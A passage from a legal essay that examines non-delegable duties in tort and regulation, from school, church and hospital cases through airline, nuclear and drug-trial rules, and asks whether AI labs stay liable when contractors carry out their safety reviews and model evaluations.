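Lord Sumption used three claims that had failed in the Court of Appeal to mark the limits of the duty. In one, *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, a hospital had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory. The hospital was not liable for the laboratory's negligence because it was not treating the person concerned, who was therefore never in its care.

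In *Myton v Woods* (1980), a local education authority had hired a taxi firm to drive children to and from school. The authority's statutory duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. It had therefore not delegated a duty to drive the children, and was not liable for the taxi firm's conduct.

In *A v Ministry of Defence*, the ministry had contracted with a hospital to treat soldiers and their families. The trial judge found no sound basis for feeling that the army was providing this treatment itself rather than arranging it. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the ministry did not control the hospital. Lord Sumption agreed with the result but not with that reason, since hirers seldom control the place where a contractor works. He thought the relevant control was over the claimant, for the purpose of doing something the defendant had taken on.

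The distinction between providing and arranging is less clear than these cases suggest. In *Introvigne*, the federal government had arranged for New South Wales to run the school, but it still lost because it had established the school and parents had enrolled their children there. Lady Hale thought a school might even be liable for a bus driver's negligence, if it had undertaken to provide transport and had put the pupils in the driver's charge instead of a teacher's.

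Australian judges have also disagreed about similar outings. Foster (2026), in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, describes a 2011 decision that a school owed a non-delegable duty to a pupil who was learning to ski with an instructor on a school trip. In 2024 another judge in New South Wales decided that the education department owed no such duty to a disabled pupil who went by school bus to a riding session during school hours. Foster thinks that decision was wrong because the facts were so close to those in *Woodland*.

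A lab could be on either side of the line. If its chatbot gives a distressed user the number of a charity's helpline, the lab has only pointed her to somebody else's service and would not normally be liable for a volunteer's carelessness. If the lab tells parents that trained people will review worrying conversations, it is offering to provide the review itself. An outside firm it hires to do the review is in much the same position as Annie's swimming teacher.

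### AA and the priest's house

On 11 February 2026, in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church*, the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, extended the duty to a church and to deliberate harm. The claimant, AA, was 13 in 1969, when Father Ronald Pickin taught scripture at his state high school in New South Wales. Pickin invited AA and other boys to his home, the presbytery, on Friday nights. He gave them alcohol and cigarettes and let them gamble on a poker machine. The trial judge found that Pickin had sexually assaulted AA there about six times.

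AA faced two legal obstacles. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the court had refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employees, and Foster explains that ministers of religion are not usually employees. (English courts are more flexible about vicarious liability, so an English claimant in AA's position would have less need for a non-delegable duty.) In *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), a majority had decided that a non-delegable duty does not cover a delegate's intentional crimes.

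The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) reports that five of the seven judges found for AA, while Justices Steward and Gleeson dissented. Six of the seven endorsed the test from *Kondis*. Three of them, Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, compared the diocese with a school in their joint reasons. The diocese had made Pickin a parish priest and expected him to get to know children well enough to guide them. It knew that children were easily led, and it alone could supervise him. Like a school, it dealt with children for its own purposes, in this case promoting its religion.

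#### Why the court overturned Lepore

The joint reasons in *AA* rejected two objections from *Lepore*. Two judges had thought that deliberately injuring someone is not negligence, but a teacher or priest who assaults a child in his care has plainly failed to take reasonable care of that child. Chief Justice Gleeson had worried that schools would become liable whenever a pupil came to harm, but the duty covers only harm that the organisation ought to have foreseen. In AA's case, the risk was foreseeable because the bishop had spoken to a different priest in 1954 about an allegation of sexual activity involving children, even though nobody had proved that the bishop knew anything about Pickin.

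Justice Edelman also pointed out that the old rule was strange, because a school could be liable if a contractor deliberately damaged a pupil's belongings but not if he deliberately injured the pupil. He quoted the legal scholar Robert Stevens, who had compared this to excusing a shop for selling bad soup because the manufacturer had poisoned it on purpose. The UK Supreme Court had already said in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017) that a deliberate wrong can breach a non-delegable duty.

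Suppose a lab owed its users such a duty, and a contractor's employee read a teenager's private conversations during a safety review and used them to blackmail her. Before *AA*, the lab could have argued in an Australian court that the duty covered only negligence, not intentional crimes such as blackmail. That argument would no longer protect it, though it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or outside the scope of its duty.

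#### How far the duty went

The judges who found for AA differed on the scope of the duty. The joint reasons covered any child under a priest's care, supervision or control as a result of the priest "purportedly performing a function" of a priest. The child did not have to be Catholic or on church property, and could be in the priest's car or at home. Justice Gordon decided only that the diocese owed a duty to child parishioners while they were in a priest's care at the presbytery. Justice Edelman wrote of child parishioners whom the priest in control of the parish had invited onto the diocese's premises. According to Mondaq's *Non delegable duties and intentional wrongs*, Justice Steward would have limited the duty to "Church events", and the trial judge had found that the Friday nights were not church events. Lawyers for a chatbot user would want to rely on the joint reasons, because the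 narrower versions depend on a building and a congregation.

The trial judge set AA's damages at A$636,480, holding the diocese vicariously liable for Pickin's assault. The High Court instead treated the breach as the diocese's own failure to ensure that Pickin took care. A statutory cap therefore applied, and the award fell to A$335,960.

Scholars disagree about whether the law should have gone this way. Foster thinks the majority was right, partly because many abusers have died, disappeared or cannot pay. Gray (2017), in *Reinvigorating Non-delegable Duties in Australia*, had argued against reviving these duties. He points out that some of the duties developed when injured people often had no claim against the contractor, a problem that modern negligence law has largely solved. He also objects that an institution can follow best practice and still be liable. Gomes and Mohseni (2025), in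 *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird*, criticise the court for moving the liability of enterprises into an area of law with "insecure foundations". Gray's historical point is fair, but a right to sue the contractor is not worth much if the contractor cannot pay, as Annie's family found.

### How American hospitals become liable

American courts often reach a similar result by looking at what the patient believed. Under the doctrine of apparent agency, a hospital can be liable for a contractor's negligence if the patient reasonably thought the hospital was providing the care. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted this doctrine in *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), except where the patient knew or should have known the doctor was independent. Patients can also sue a hospital for its own negligence in choosing or supervising doctors.

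Alaska's Supreme Court went further in *Jackson v. Power* (1987) and held that a hospital had a non-delegable duty to provide careful doctors in its emergency room. The legislature later allowed hospitals to avoid liability for a contractor doctor if they told patients that the doctor was a contractor and the doctor had enough insurance. In England, such a notice would probably protect a hospital less. Lady Hale took it for granted in *Woodland* that a hospital is liable for a nurse's carelessness whether the nurse is on its staff or comes from an agency.

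A few American lawyers have argued for a stricter rule. Gray cites a 1995 article by Adam Milani, which argues that health care providers should be liable when employees assault patients, even if the assault falls outside the scope of employment. Milani traces strict liability to medieval innkeepers, whose guests had to rely on them for protection.

If American courts treated labs like hospitals, a lab's liability for an outside reviewer would depend heavily on how the lab presented its service. If a user reasonably believed that the lab's own safety team was reading her messages, the lab could be liable under apparent agency. A clear notice that another firm did the reviewing might defeat the claim.

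### A teenager, a business customer and a bystander

The English and Australian judges had hospitals, schools and churches in mind, so applying their tests to a lab takes some guesswork. A chatbot is also not a contractor, so someone harmed by its replies would naturally complain that the lab designed or tested it badly. Much of *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death, was about design. A non-delegable duty becomes useful when another firm did the careless work.

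Suppose a 15-year-old confides in a lab's chatbot every night. One night, the lab's software flags her messages about suicide and sends them to an outside firm, where a reviewer closes the alert without reading it. She seriously injures herself later that night.

She is vulnerable because she is a child, and the alert also gave the lab reason to think she was in danger. She had no say in who reviewed her messages. The reviewer was careless in the job that the lab had handed over. The other two features are harder to prove, because a court would have to find that she was in the lab's charge or care and that reviewing her messages was part of a duty the lab had taken on towards her. If the lab reviewed messages only to catch people breaking its rules, and had told nobody that it would help users in danger, she would probably fail on both.

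Her case would be much stronger if the lab had marketed the service for teenagers, or if her parents had let her use it because the lab promised to watch for signs of self-harm. Records showing that the lab could have contacted her parents would also help. Her case would be weaker if she had told the lab she was 25 and it had no reason to doubt her. If she had been using another company's app built on the lab's model, that company would be the more obvious defendant, because she had dealt with it, not the lab. An adult would also have to prove some special dependence. A depressed man using a service that a lab advertised as therapy might be able to prove it, but someone asking for help with a spreadsheet would not.

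Suppose the lab hires an outside firm to test the model, the firm does the tests badly, and a company that bought access to the model for its customer-service system loses money when the model gives customers wrong answers. The firm may well have been negligent in the very job it was given, but the claim lacks most of the other features. The company is not especially vulnerable, and the lab had no custody of it to hand over. The company may not know which testers the lab uses, but it can ask, negotiate or buy from a competitor.

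The company would do better to rely on its contract with the lab. Lord Sumption noted that someone who contracts to do work normally promises that whoever does the work will be careful. Whether the company can recover then depends on what the lab agreed to do and on any limits in the contract.

The company's position would change if it had entrusted property to the lab, because the *Kondis* test covers property as well as people. In *Morris v C W Martin & Sons*, which English and Australian judges now treat as a case about a non-delegable duty, a firm was liable after its employee stole a fur the firm had received for cleaning. To rely on that case, the company would have to persuade a court to treat confidential files like physical goods.

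The bystander has the weakest case. Suppose a stranger uses the model to plan an attack on her, and an outside firm carelessly built the safeguard that should have stopped him. It helps her case that she had no say in the lab's choice of contractor and that the contractor was careless in its main task. But she had never dealt with the lab and was not in its care, and the lab had taken on no duty towards her in particular that it could have handed to the contractor. She may have depended on the safeguard without knowing it existed, but no more than everyone else did. She would need to rely on the rules about hazardous work or on a statute.

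Earlier contact with the lab could improve her chances. For example, she might have reported that a man was using the chatbot to plan an attack on her, and the lab might have replied that its safety team would monitor his account. If the lab then left the monitoring to a careless contractor, she could point to a relationship and a specific promise. An English court might still object that she was never in the lab's custody or care. The Australian test is more favourable to her, because she could argue that the lab's reply had placed it in a position of particular responsibility for her safety.

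### Is talking to a chatbot custody?

The obvious objection to the teenager's claim is that nobody had custody of her. A lab cannot make a user do anything, and she could close the app whenever she liked, whereas Annie had to go to school and obey her teachers or risk punishment. The lab is not with the user and usually does not know where she is. Her parents may not know she uses the chatbot, in which case they have not entrusted her to it. If conversation alone were enough to create custody, a novelist who replied to a fan's letters might have custody of the fan.

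The best reply begins with dependence. Lord Sumption said that control over the claimant varies in intensity, and AA's experience suggests that it need not involve force or a formal power to punish. AA walked to the presbytery himself, and kept going because he could not think how to disobey a priest. When he felt unable to continue, he stopped, and was surprised that nothing happened. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night might also find it very hard to stop, and might follow its advice over her parents'. If the lab had designed the chatbot to build familiarity and keep her talking, it would have encouraged this for its own purposes. The joint reasons would also help her answer the point that she was at home, since according to them a child can be under a priest's control in the child's own house.

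The comparison has limits. AA had learned from childhood that priests represented God and that he should obey them without question, whereas few children learn that about a chatbot. His parents trusted priests and knew he was going to see this one. The diocese had put a man in a position of authority over him, but a reviewer who never speaks to the teenager has no personal authority over her. A judge might find her vulnerable because of her dependence, but that dependence alone probably would not show that the lab had taken charge of her.

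The lab's own promises could help to fill that gap. Justice Edelman explained in *AA* that a person can take on a duty by giving an assurance to particular people or to the public, or by starting a task. Nobody has to pay for the promise. A court interprets the defendant's words and conduct objectively to decide whether it undertook only to be careful itself or also to see that others were careful.

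Some labs have made promises of this kind. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said a small team of trained people would review signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and that it would contact parents if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. A parent who linked accounts because of that statement would have a respectable argument that OpenAI had undertaken to provide the reviews, not merely to find someone who would. A vague statement that a company takes safety seriously should not have the same effect, because no parent could reasonably understand it as an offer to look after a child.

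Some lawyers would resist even this. Morgan doubts that the idea of assuming responsibility helps to explain non-delegable duties at all. A judge who already wants to impose liability can easily find a suitable promise on a website, though that danger is smaller when the promise is specific and the parents can show that they relied on it. An English court could still require actual custody or care, so the teenager would probably lose there unless the lab had taken an active role in watching over her. She would have a better chance in Australia, but judges there would still have to extend the law well beyond the case of a parish priest.

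If she won, the duty would probably cover only what the lab had undertaken. The lab might be liable when a contractor ignored an alert about her, but not for every bad answer its chatbot gave her. Labs could also respond to such a ruling by promising less. Schools cannot easily do that, because the law requires them to teach and supervise their pupils. A lab would be in a similar position only if a statute required it to monitor its users.

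## Safety duties that statutes and licences attach to one company

A lab can stop making promises about its users' safety, but it cannot opt out of a duty set by statute. Legislatures and regulators often put a safety duty on one named party, such as the owner of a car or the holder of an airline's operating certificate. If that party pays someone else to do the work, legislatures or courts have to decide who is legally responsible for any mistakes.

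A law may let a regulator fine the named party or revoke its licence, let an injured person sue that party for damages, or do both. Most licensing rules create only the regulator's power.

### A car owner and her mechanic

In a 1968 California case, Kathleen Maloney had stopped at a traffic light when Ramona Rath's car hit hers from behind. Rath's brakes had failed without warning. About three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled them and fitted a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against the front wheel until it burst. Two weeks before the accident, the same mechanic had inspected and repaired the car after another collision but had done nothing to the brakes.

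California's Vehicle Code required drivers to keep their brakes in good working order. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), breaking that rule created a presumption that Rath had been negligent. Chief Justice Traynor accepted that she had rebutted it, because only a mechanic could have spotted the fault. He also refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failure, because most accidents have several causes and he thought only the legislature could work out who should be strictly liable to whom.

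Rath still lost, because the court held that her duty to take reasonable care of her brakes was non-delegable and the mechanic had been negligent. It sent the case back for a trial on damages only.

The Vehicle Code did not mention mechanics. The court relied mainly on two sections of the second *Restatement of Torts* to derive a non-delegable duty from the statute. Section 423 covers activities that threaten death or serious injury unless someone maintains the equipment carefully. Section 424, which is more useful for AI, applies to anyone whom a statute or regulation requires to provide "specified safeguards or precautions" for the safety of others. If a contractor fails to provide them, the hirer is liable to the people the rule was meant to protect.

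Traynor also gave practical reasons. The owner benefits most from the car. She chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with enough money to pay damages, and can demand an indemnity. Her insurance spreads the cost. Nearly all of this is true of a lab and its contractors, and a lab is much better placed than a motorist to investigate the people it hires. But someone suing a lab would have difficulty finding a statute as specific as the rule on brakes.

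### A lawyer and a process server

New York's highest court reached a similar result for a licensed profession in *Kleeman v. Rheingold* (1993). A woman's lawyers had only a few days left before the deadline to sue her doctor for malpractice. They sent the papers to an outside agency with instructions to serve them immediately, but the agency's process server gave them to the doctor's secretary instead of the doctor. By the time a court ruled that this did not count as valid service, the deadline had passed, so the woman sued her lawyers.

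Judge Titone held that the lawyers had a non-delegable duty to their client to serve the papers with care. He admitted that no clear criteria exist for identifying such duties. Judges usually consider, as a matter of policy, whether a responsibility is "so important to the community" that the hirer should not be able to transfer it. In this case he relied on the importance of the task, since a mistake could deprive the client of her day in court. He also noted that clients generally assume their lawyer, or someone under the lawyer's direction, will serve the papers, and that the state had given lawyers the exclusive right to practise law on the understanding that they were competent and careful.

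In response to the last point, the lawyers reasonably argued that New York licensed process servers as well. Titone answered that the state did so to protect people from losing lawsuits they had never heard about, not to relieve lawyers of their responsibilities. A court could give a similar answer to a lab that hired a government-accredited testing firm. It would ask whether the accreditation scheme was supposed to replace the lab's responsibility or only to keep bad testers out of the market.

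The duty in *Kleeman v. Rheingold* covered only one task and protected only clients. The court left open what a lawyer might owe to other people whom a process server wrongs. The client still had to prove that the process server was negligent and that she would have won against the doctor. A separate opinion would have let her claim continue without any new duty, because the lawyers might have been negligent themselves. They had not used a procedure that would have extended the deadline, and the agency allegedly had a reputation for sloppy work. That reasoning would not help a client whose lawyer had been careful.

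Courts have since applied the ruling to other contractors. In a 2015 New York case, a law firm argued that it was not responsible for an outside lawyer who had failed to start a client's case in time. The trial judge pointed out that the law had been clear since 1993.

The argument from exclusive franchises is weaker for labs, because nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. The argument from expectations might help some customers, who probably assume that a company tests its own products. But a stranger harmed by the model has no such relationship with the lab and cannot rely on *Kleeman*.

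### Keeping responsibility for contracted work

Regulators of dangerous industries often decide in advance which duties a company cannot delegate. Rath and the New York lawyers learned that their duties were non-delegable only after someone had sued them.

#### Nuclear plants

Appendix B to Part 50 of the American nuclear regulations governs quality assurance at nuclear plants, from design and purchasing to testing and repair. A company that applies for or holds a licence may have contractors set up and run its entire quality programme, but the company "shall retain responsibility" for the programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can therefore hold the licence holder to account even when a contractor carried out the inspections.

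The licence holder must also assess how well its contractors control quality, and do so more often when the product is important or complex. Documents showing that equipment meets the requirements must be at the plant before anyone installs it. People may not inspect their own work, and quality staff need enough independence from cost and schedule to raise problems. The criteria on records and audits, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, require the company to keep records of test and inspection results, who each inspector was, and what was done about any deficiency. Under similar rules, a lab that filed a contractor's test report would also need to show who ran the tests, what qualified them, and how the lab had dealt with the failures they found.

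The NRC may loosen these requirements. In July 2026 it proposed an alternative to Appendix B that would remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC presented the alternative as optional for licence holders and better aligned with international standards. With less direct oversight of suppliers, the NRC would have to rely more on the licence holders' own checks.

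#### Airlines

The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* makes an American airline "primarily responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft. The airline may arrange for another company to maintain them, but this "does not relieve" the airline of that responsibility. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take action against the airline for what the contractor did.

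In 2015 the FAA added rules on maintenance contractors. The airline must be directly in charge of scheduled maintenance and of any job that could endanger a flight if done badly. Its representative must be available to give instructions and make decisions, but the airline does not have to watch every mechanic. The contractor has to follow the airline's manual. The airline must give the FAA a list of its maintenance contractors, with the address and type of work at each site, and update it by the end of each month. Its records must describe each job and identify the outside person who did the work and the individual who approved it.

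These rules undermine the usual reason for excusing hirers, which is that they have no right to control how a contractor works. An airline has a legal duty to control how its contractors work. If a statute required labs to supervise contractors this closely, claimants could rely on that duty in court even if the statute gave them no right to sue. Close supervision would suit data labelling better than outside evaluation, which is useful partly because the lab does not tell the evaluator what to find.

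#### Financial firms

The European Union has a similar rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under Article 28 of its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a firm that buys services from outside technology companies remains "fully responsible" for meeting its obligations. The firm must keep a register of all these contracts, report new ones to its supervisor at least once a year, and tell the supervisor in good time if it plans to outsource a critical or important function. It must also have a plan for leaving a supplier of such a function without disrupting its business.

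DORA also gives EU authorities some direct power over suppliers. They can designate a technology company as critical to the financial system, then inspect it and make recommendations. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the big American cloud providers. Banks that use these companies are still responsible for their own compliance. A bank that ran its fraud checks on a lab's model would have to answer to its supervisor if the model failed.

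### ValuJet Flight 592

An airline can lose track of maintenance even when it is fully responsible for it by law. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire soon after taking off from Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

ValuJet was a low-cost airline that contracted out its heavy maintenance. One contractor, SabreTech, removed old oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks, while overhauling some of ValuJet's aircraft in Miami. A generator gets hot enough to start a fire if it is set off. The work card required mechanics to put a safety cap on each unused generator. SabreTech had no caps and nobody fitted any, but mechanics signed the cards anyway. A shipping clerk later sent the generators back to ValuJet in cardboard boxes, with paperwork describing them as empty, and ValuJet's staff accepted them as cargo on Flight 592.

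The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, identified three probable causes in 1997. SabreTech had failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly. ValuJet had failed to oversee its contract maintenance programme properly. The FAA had failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board added that the FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's heavy maintenance, including the airline's oversight of its contractors.

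The rule that outsourcing "does not relieve" an airline of responsibility was already in force. It let the FAA hold ValuJet to account, and the airline agreed to stop flying in June 1996 and stayed grounded for about three months. But the rule had not led anyone at ValuJet to check whether SabreTech had fitted the caps. The 2015 rules are more useful here because they require the airline to have procedures for overseeing the work. Unless a lab checks some of the tests itself, a report marked "all tests completed" leaves it in much the same position as ValuJet with its signed work cards.

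ValuJet's responsibility did not protect its contractor, SabreTech, from criminal liability. A federal jury convicted SabreTech on nine counts in 1999. An appeals court overturned eight of them in 2001, leaving only the company's conviction for failing to train its staff.

If an injured person sued, a court might also have to decide whether the fatal mistake was collateral negligence. The airline could argue that it had handed over maintenance and that mislabelling a box was a shipping mistake. That argument would be weak, because fitting the caps was part of the maintenance job and would probably have prevented the fire. A lab might make a similar argument if a firm tested its model well but sent the results to the wrong person.

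### Drug trials, where a company can transfer its duties

American drug regulation, by contrast, lets a company transfer its safety duties. A company that sponsors a clinical trial has to choose qualified investigators, monitor the trial and report new risks to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the trial rules in the eCFR, it may transfer any or all of these obligations to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others, but it must do so in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some of them, the document has to describe each one transferred, and the sponsor keeps the rest.

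A contractor that takes on a drug sponsor's obligation is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails to meet it. The sponsor's application must name the contractor and list the obligations transferred, according to FDA's *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4*. Whoever has the record-keeping duties must track shipments of the drug and any financial interests of the investigators, keep the records for two years after the drug's approval, and let FDA inspectors copy them.

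This lets the FDA know which company was supposed to do what and punish the firm that did the work. Under an international guideline that the FDA has adopted as guidance, the sponsor is still ultimately responsible for the trial, but guidance does not have the force of a regulation.

The rule covers only regulatory action, so it does not settle what happens if a patient sues. A sponsor might argue that section 424 of the *Restatement* no longer applies to it, because the regulations no longer require it to provide the safeguard. The patient could reply that the transfer rule is meant to help the FDA enforce its regulations, not to take away her claim. She could also allege that the sponsor chose the contractor negligently.

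Copying this rule for AI would be risky, because a lab could transfer its testing duties to a small firm with little to lose and then release the model based on that firm's work. The drug industry has another safeguard, since the FDA decides whether a drug goes on sale. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require a public authority to approve a model before release.

### Who owes the duties in the AI laws

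The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Act presumes a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

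A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A lab could not escape these duties by paying another firm to build the model. (Other EU rules deal with businesses that modify a lab's model or build products on it.)

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

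New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like that law, the amended Act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no duties under it.

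None of these laws has a clause like the airline rule's, which says that hiring a contractor does not relieve the company of responsibility. A regulator hardly needs one, because each law puts its duties on the developer or provider and offers no way to transfer them. However, the laws lack the detail that makes the airline and nuclear rules work. The AI Act requires documentation that covers internal or external adversarial testing, and California makes developers keep, for five years, any information they redact from their published documents. But a lab does not have to regularly give regulators a list of its safety contractors or show that it has checked their work.

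### Whether hiring an evaluator discharges anything

Of these documents, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has the strictest rules on outside evaluators. It is voluntary, and most of the leading American labs have signed its chapter on safety and security, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment.

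Hiring an evaluator therefore fulfils one commitment in the Code, but not the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the lab still owes if the evaluator misses something. Following the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but not conclusive proof of it. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so a lab that used a good evaluator might pay less.

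California does not require outside evaluation. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work, and its report on a new model must state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. New York's amended law takes the same approach.

An outside evaluation might still help a lab defend itself under California's SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that repeated a respected firm's mistaken finding would have a better defence than one that had made up its own. The defence would not cover a lab's failure to follow its own published framework. None of these laws gives a lab immunity in return for an outside certificate, though some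 American proposals would.

Outsourcing safety work can also remove whistleblower protection from the people who do it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, but this protection does not cover independent contractors. A staff tester who warned the state about such a danger could sue if the lab retaliated, while a tester at an outside firm would have to look for protection in the contract or in other statutes.

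Evaluators do not answer to the regulators under these laws. If a testing firm skips half its tests, California can act against the lab but has no equivalent of the FDA's power over a contract research organisation. Direct penalties for careless testers would be a sensible addition, provided that the lab also stayed responsible. The drug rule allows the contractor's responsibility to replace the company's.

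### Penalties for the lab and compensation for the victim

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties do not compensate people injured by a model, and none of the three laws gives those people a right to claim damages. New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue.

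States can also use other laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. Even if California wins, anyone hurt in one of those incidents would probably have to bring their own claim.

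In older industries, the airline, drug-trial and DORA rules similarly give powers to regulators, and an injured person normally has to rely on the general law of negligence or contract. The United States has a separate compensation statute for nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Kierans and colleagues describe as capping liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry.

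In the United States, a claimant may still be able to use a safety statute in an ordinary negligence case, as Maloney did. In a later case about brakes, the Supreme Court of California explained that the law presumes negligence when someone breaks a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. Section 424 can then make the hirer liable for the contractor's carelessness.

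Most victims would struggle to use this route under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its purpose might cover the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply, but it does not cover a teenager harmed by a chatbot's advice.

Those victims would then have to identify a "specified" safeguard. The lab would argue that SB 53 is about transparency and specifies no tests, since each company writes its own framework. The victims could answer that the statute requires the company to follow its framework. If the framework promised that an independent firm would test whether each new model could help with attacks on infrastructure, and the firm did so carelessly, the victims would have a respectable argument. That argument would fail if the framework promised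 only "appropriate" testing, so labs have good reason to prefer that wording. The claim would be harder still in New York, because a judge might see it as a way round the legislature's decision not to let individuals enforce the Act.

Published standards could also help victims prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is customary. They cite a 1932 decision that a tugboat should have carried a working radio although few tugboats did. The Code of Practice might similarly be evidence that a careful lab has outsiders test its models. That would help to prove a lab negligent for not hiring an evaluator, but it would not make the lab liable for the negligence of an evaluator it did hire.

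In Europe, a lab's liability to victims depends partly on national law. The Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the EU's new product liability rules cover only some kinds of harm. German law lets people claim damages from someone who breaks a statute meant to protect them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that rules on car emissions protect individual buyers, and Germany's highest civil court then allowed buyers to claim. A victim could argue that Article 55 of the AI Act protects individuals too, although its references to risks across the Union suggest a broader purpose. Even if that argument succeeded, the claim would require fault, and German courts do not ordinarily attribute an independent contractor's fault to the hirer, so a lab that had chosen and supervised a reputable testing firm could still avoid paying.

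## Who should bear the loss: incentives, insolvency and indemnities

If a lab is not liable for a careless testing firm's mistakes, the victim can still sue the firm, but will recover little if the firm has little money. Such a firm also has less reason to be careful, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money or insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. Their work on such companies gives the best practical reason for holding labs liable for their contractors, and helps identify cases where that reason does not apply.

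### A $2 million precaution

Suppose a contractor's work for a lab carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cause $500 million of harm to outsiders. A $2 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is well worth buying.

The contractor has only $20 million, so an accident would ruin it but could not cost it more than that, however large the harm. The precaution therefore saves the contractor 1% of $20 million, or $0.2 million, on average. If it cares only about money, it will not spend $2 million on the precaution. A solvent lab liable for the whole loss would save $5 million on average, so it would pay for the precaution, either through a higher fee to the contractor or by doing the job itself.

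| Who is liable | Most it can lose | What the precaution saves it | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with $20 million | $20 million | $0.2 million | No |
| Small lab with $100 million | $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Contractor with $300 million | $300 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Large, solvent lab | $500 million | $5 million | Yes |

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general theory in the 1980s. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, summarise the model. A firm spends an amount *e* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*e*) of an accident causing damage *D*. If the firm has to pay for all the damage, it chooses *e* to minimise *e* + *p*(*e*) × *D*. That is also the total cost to society, so the firm stops spending at the right point, where another dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected damage. If its assets *A* are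 smaller than *D*, it minimises *e* + *p*(*e*) × *A* instead and stops too early. (Another economist, T. Randolph Beard, showed in 1990 that a richer firm is not always a safer one when the size of the damage is uncertain.)

In the table, whoever is liable pays even if nobody was careless. Liability under a non-delegable duty normally requires that someone was careless, which improves the incentives somewhat. If taking the precaution counts as reasonable care, a contractor that takes it owes nothing when an accident happens anyway. The precaution then saves the $20 million contractor the whole 2% risk of ruin, worth $0.4 million. That contractor would still skip the precaution, but the amount a contractor must have at stake to take it falls from $200 million to $100 million.

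### Paying to check the contractor's work

The discussion so far has assumed that the lab knows whether the contractor took the precaution, but often it will not. According to *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002), Alan Sykes and Lewis Kornhauser were the first to analyse vicarious liability as a principal-agent problem. When the agent can pay for any harm, it makes little difference which of them the law holds liable, because they can shift the cost through the price of the work. When the agent cannot pay, making the principal liable reduces accidents only if the principal can influence how much care the agent takes.

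A bonus for each year without an accident would have to be about $180 million, because taking the precaution raises the contractor's chance of earning it by only one percentage point. Inspections are much cheaper because the lab can check directly whether the contractor took the precaution. Suppose the lab inspects half of the jobs and withholds a $4 million fee whenever it finds that the contractor skipped the precaution. Skipping it would then cost the contractor an average of $2 million in lost fees, plus the $0.2 million of extra accident risk, so the contractor takes the precaution.

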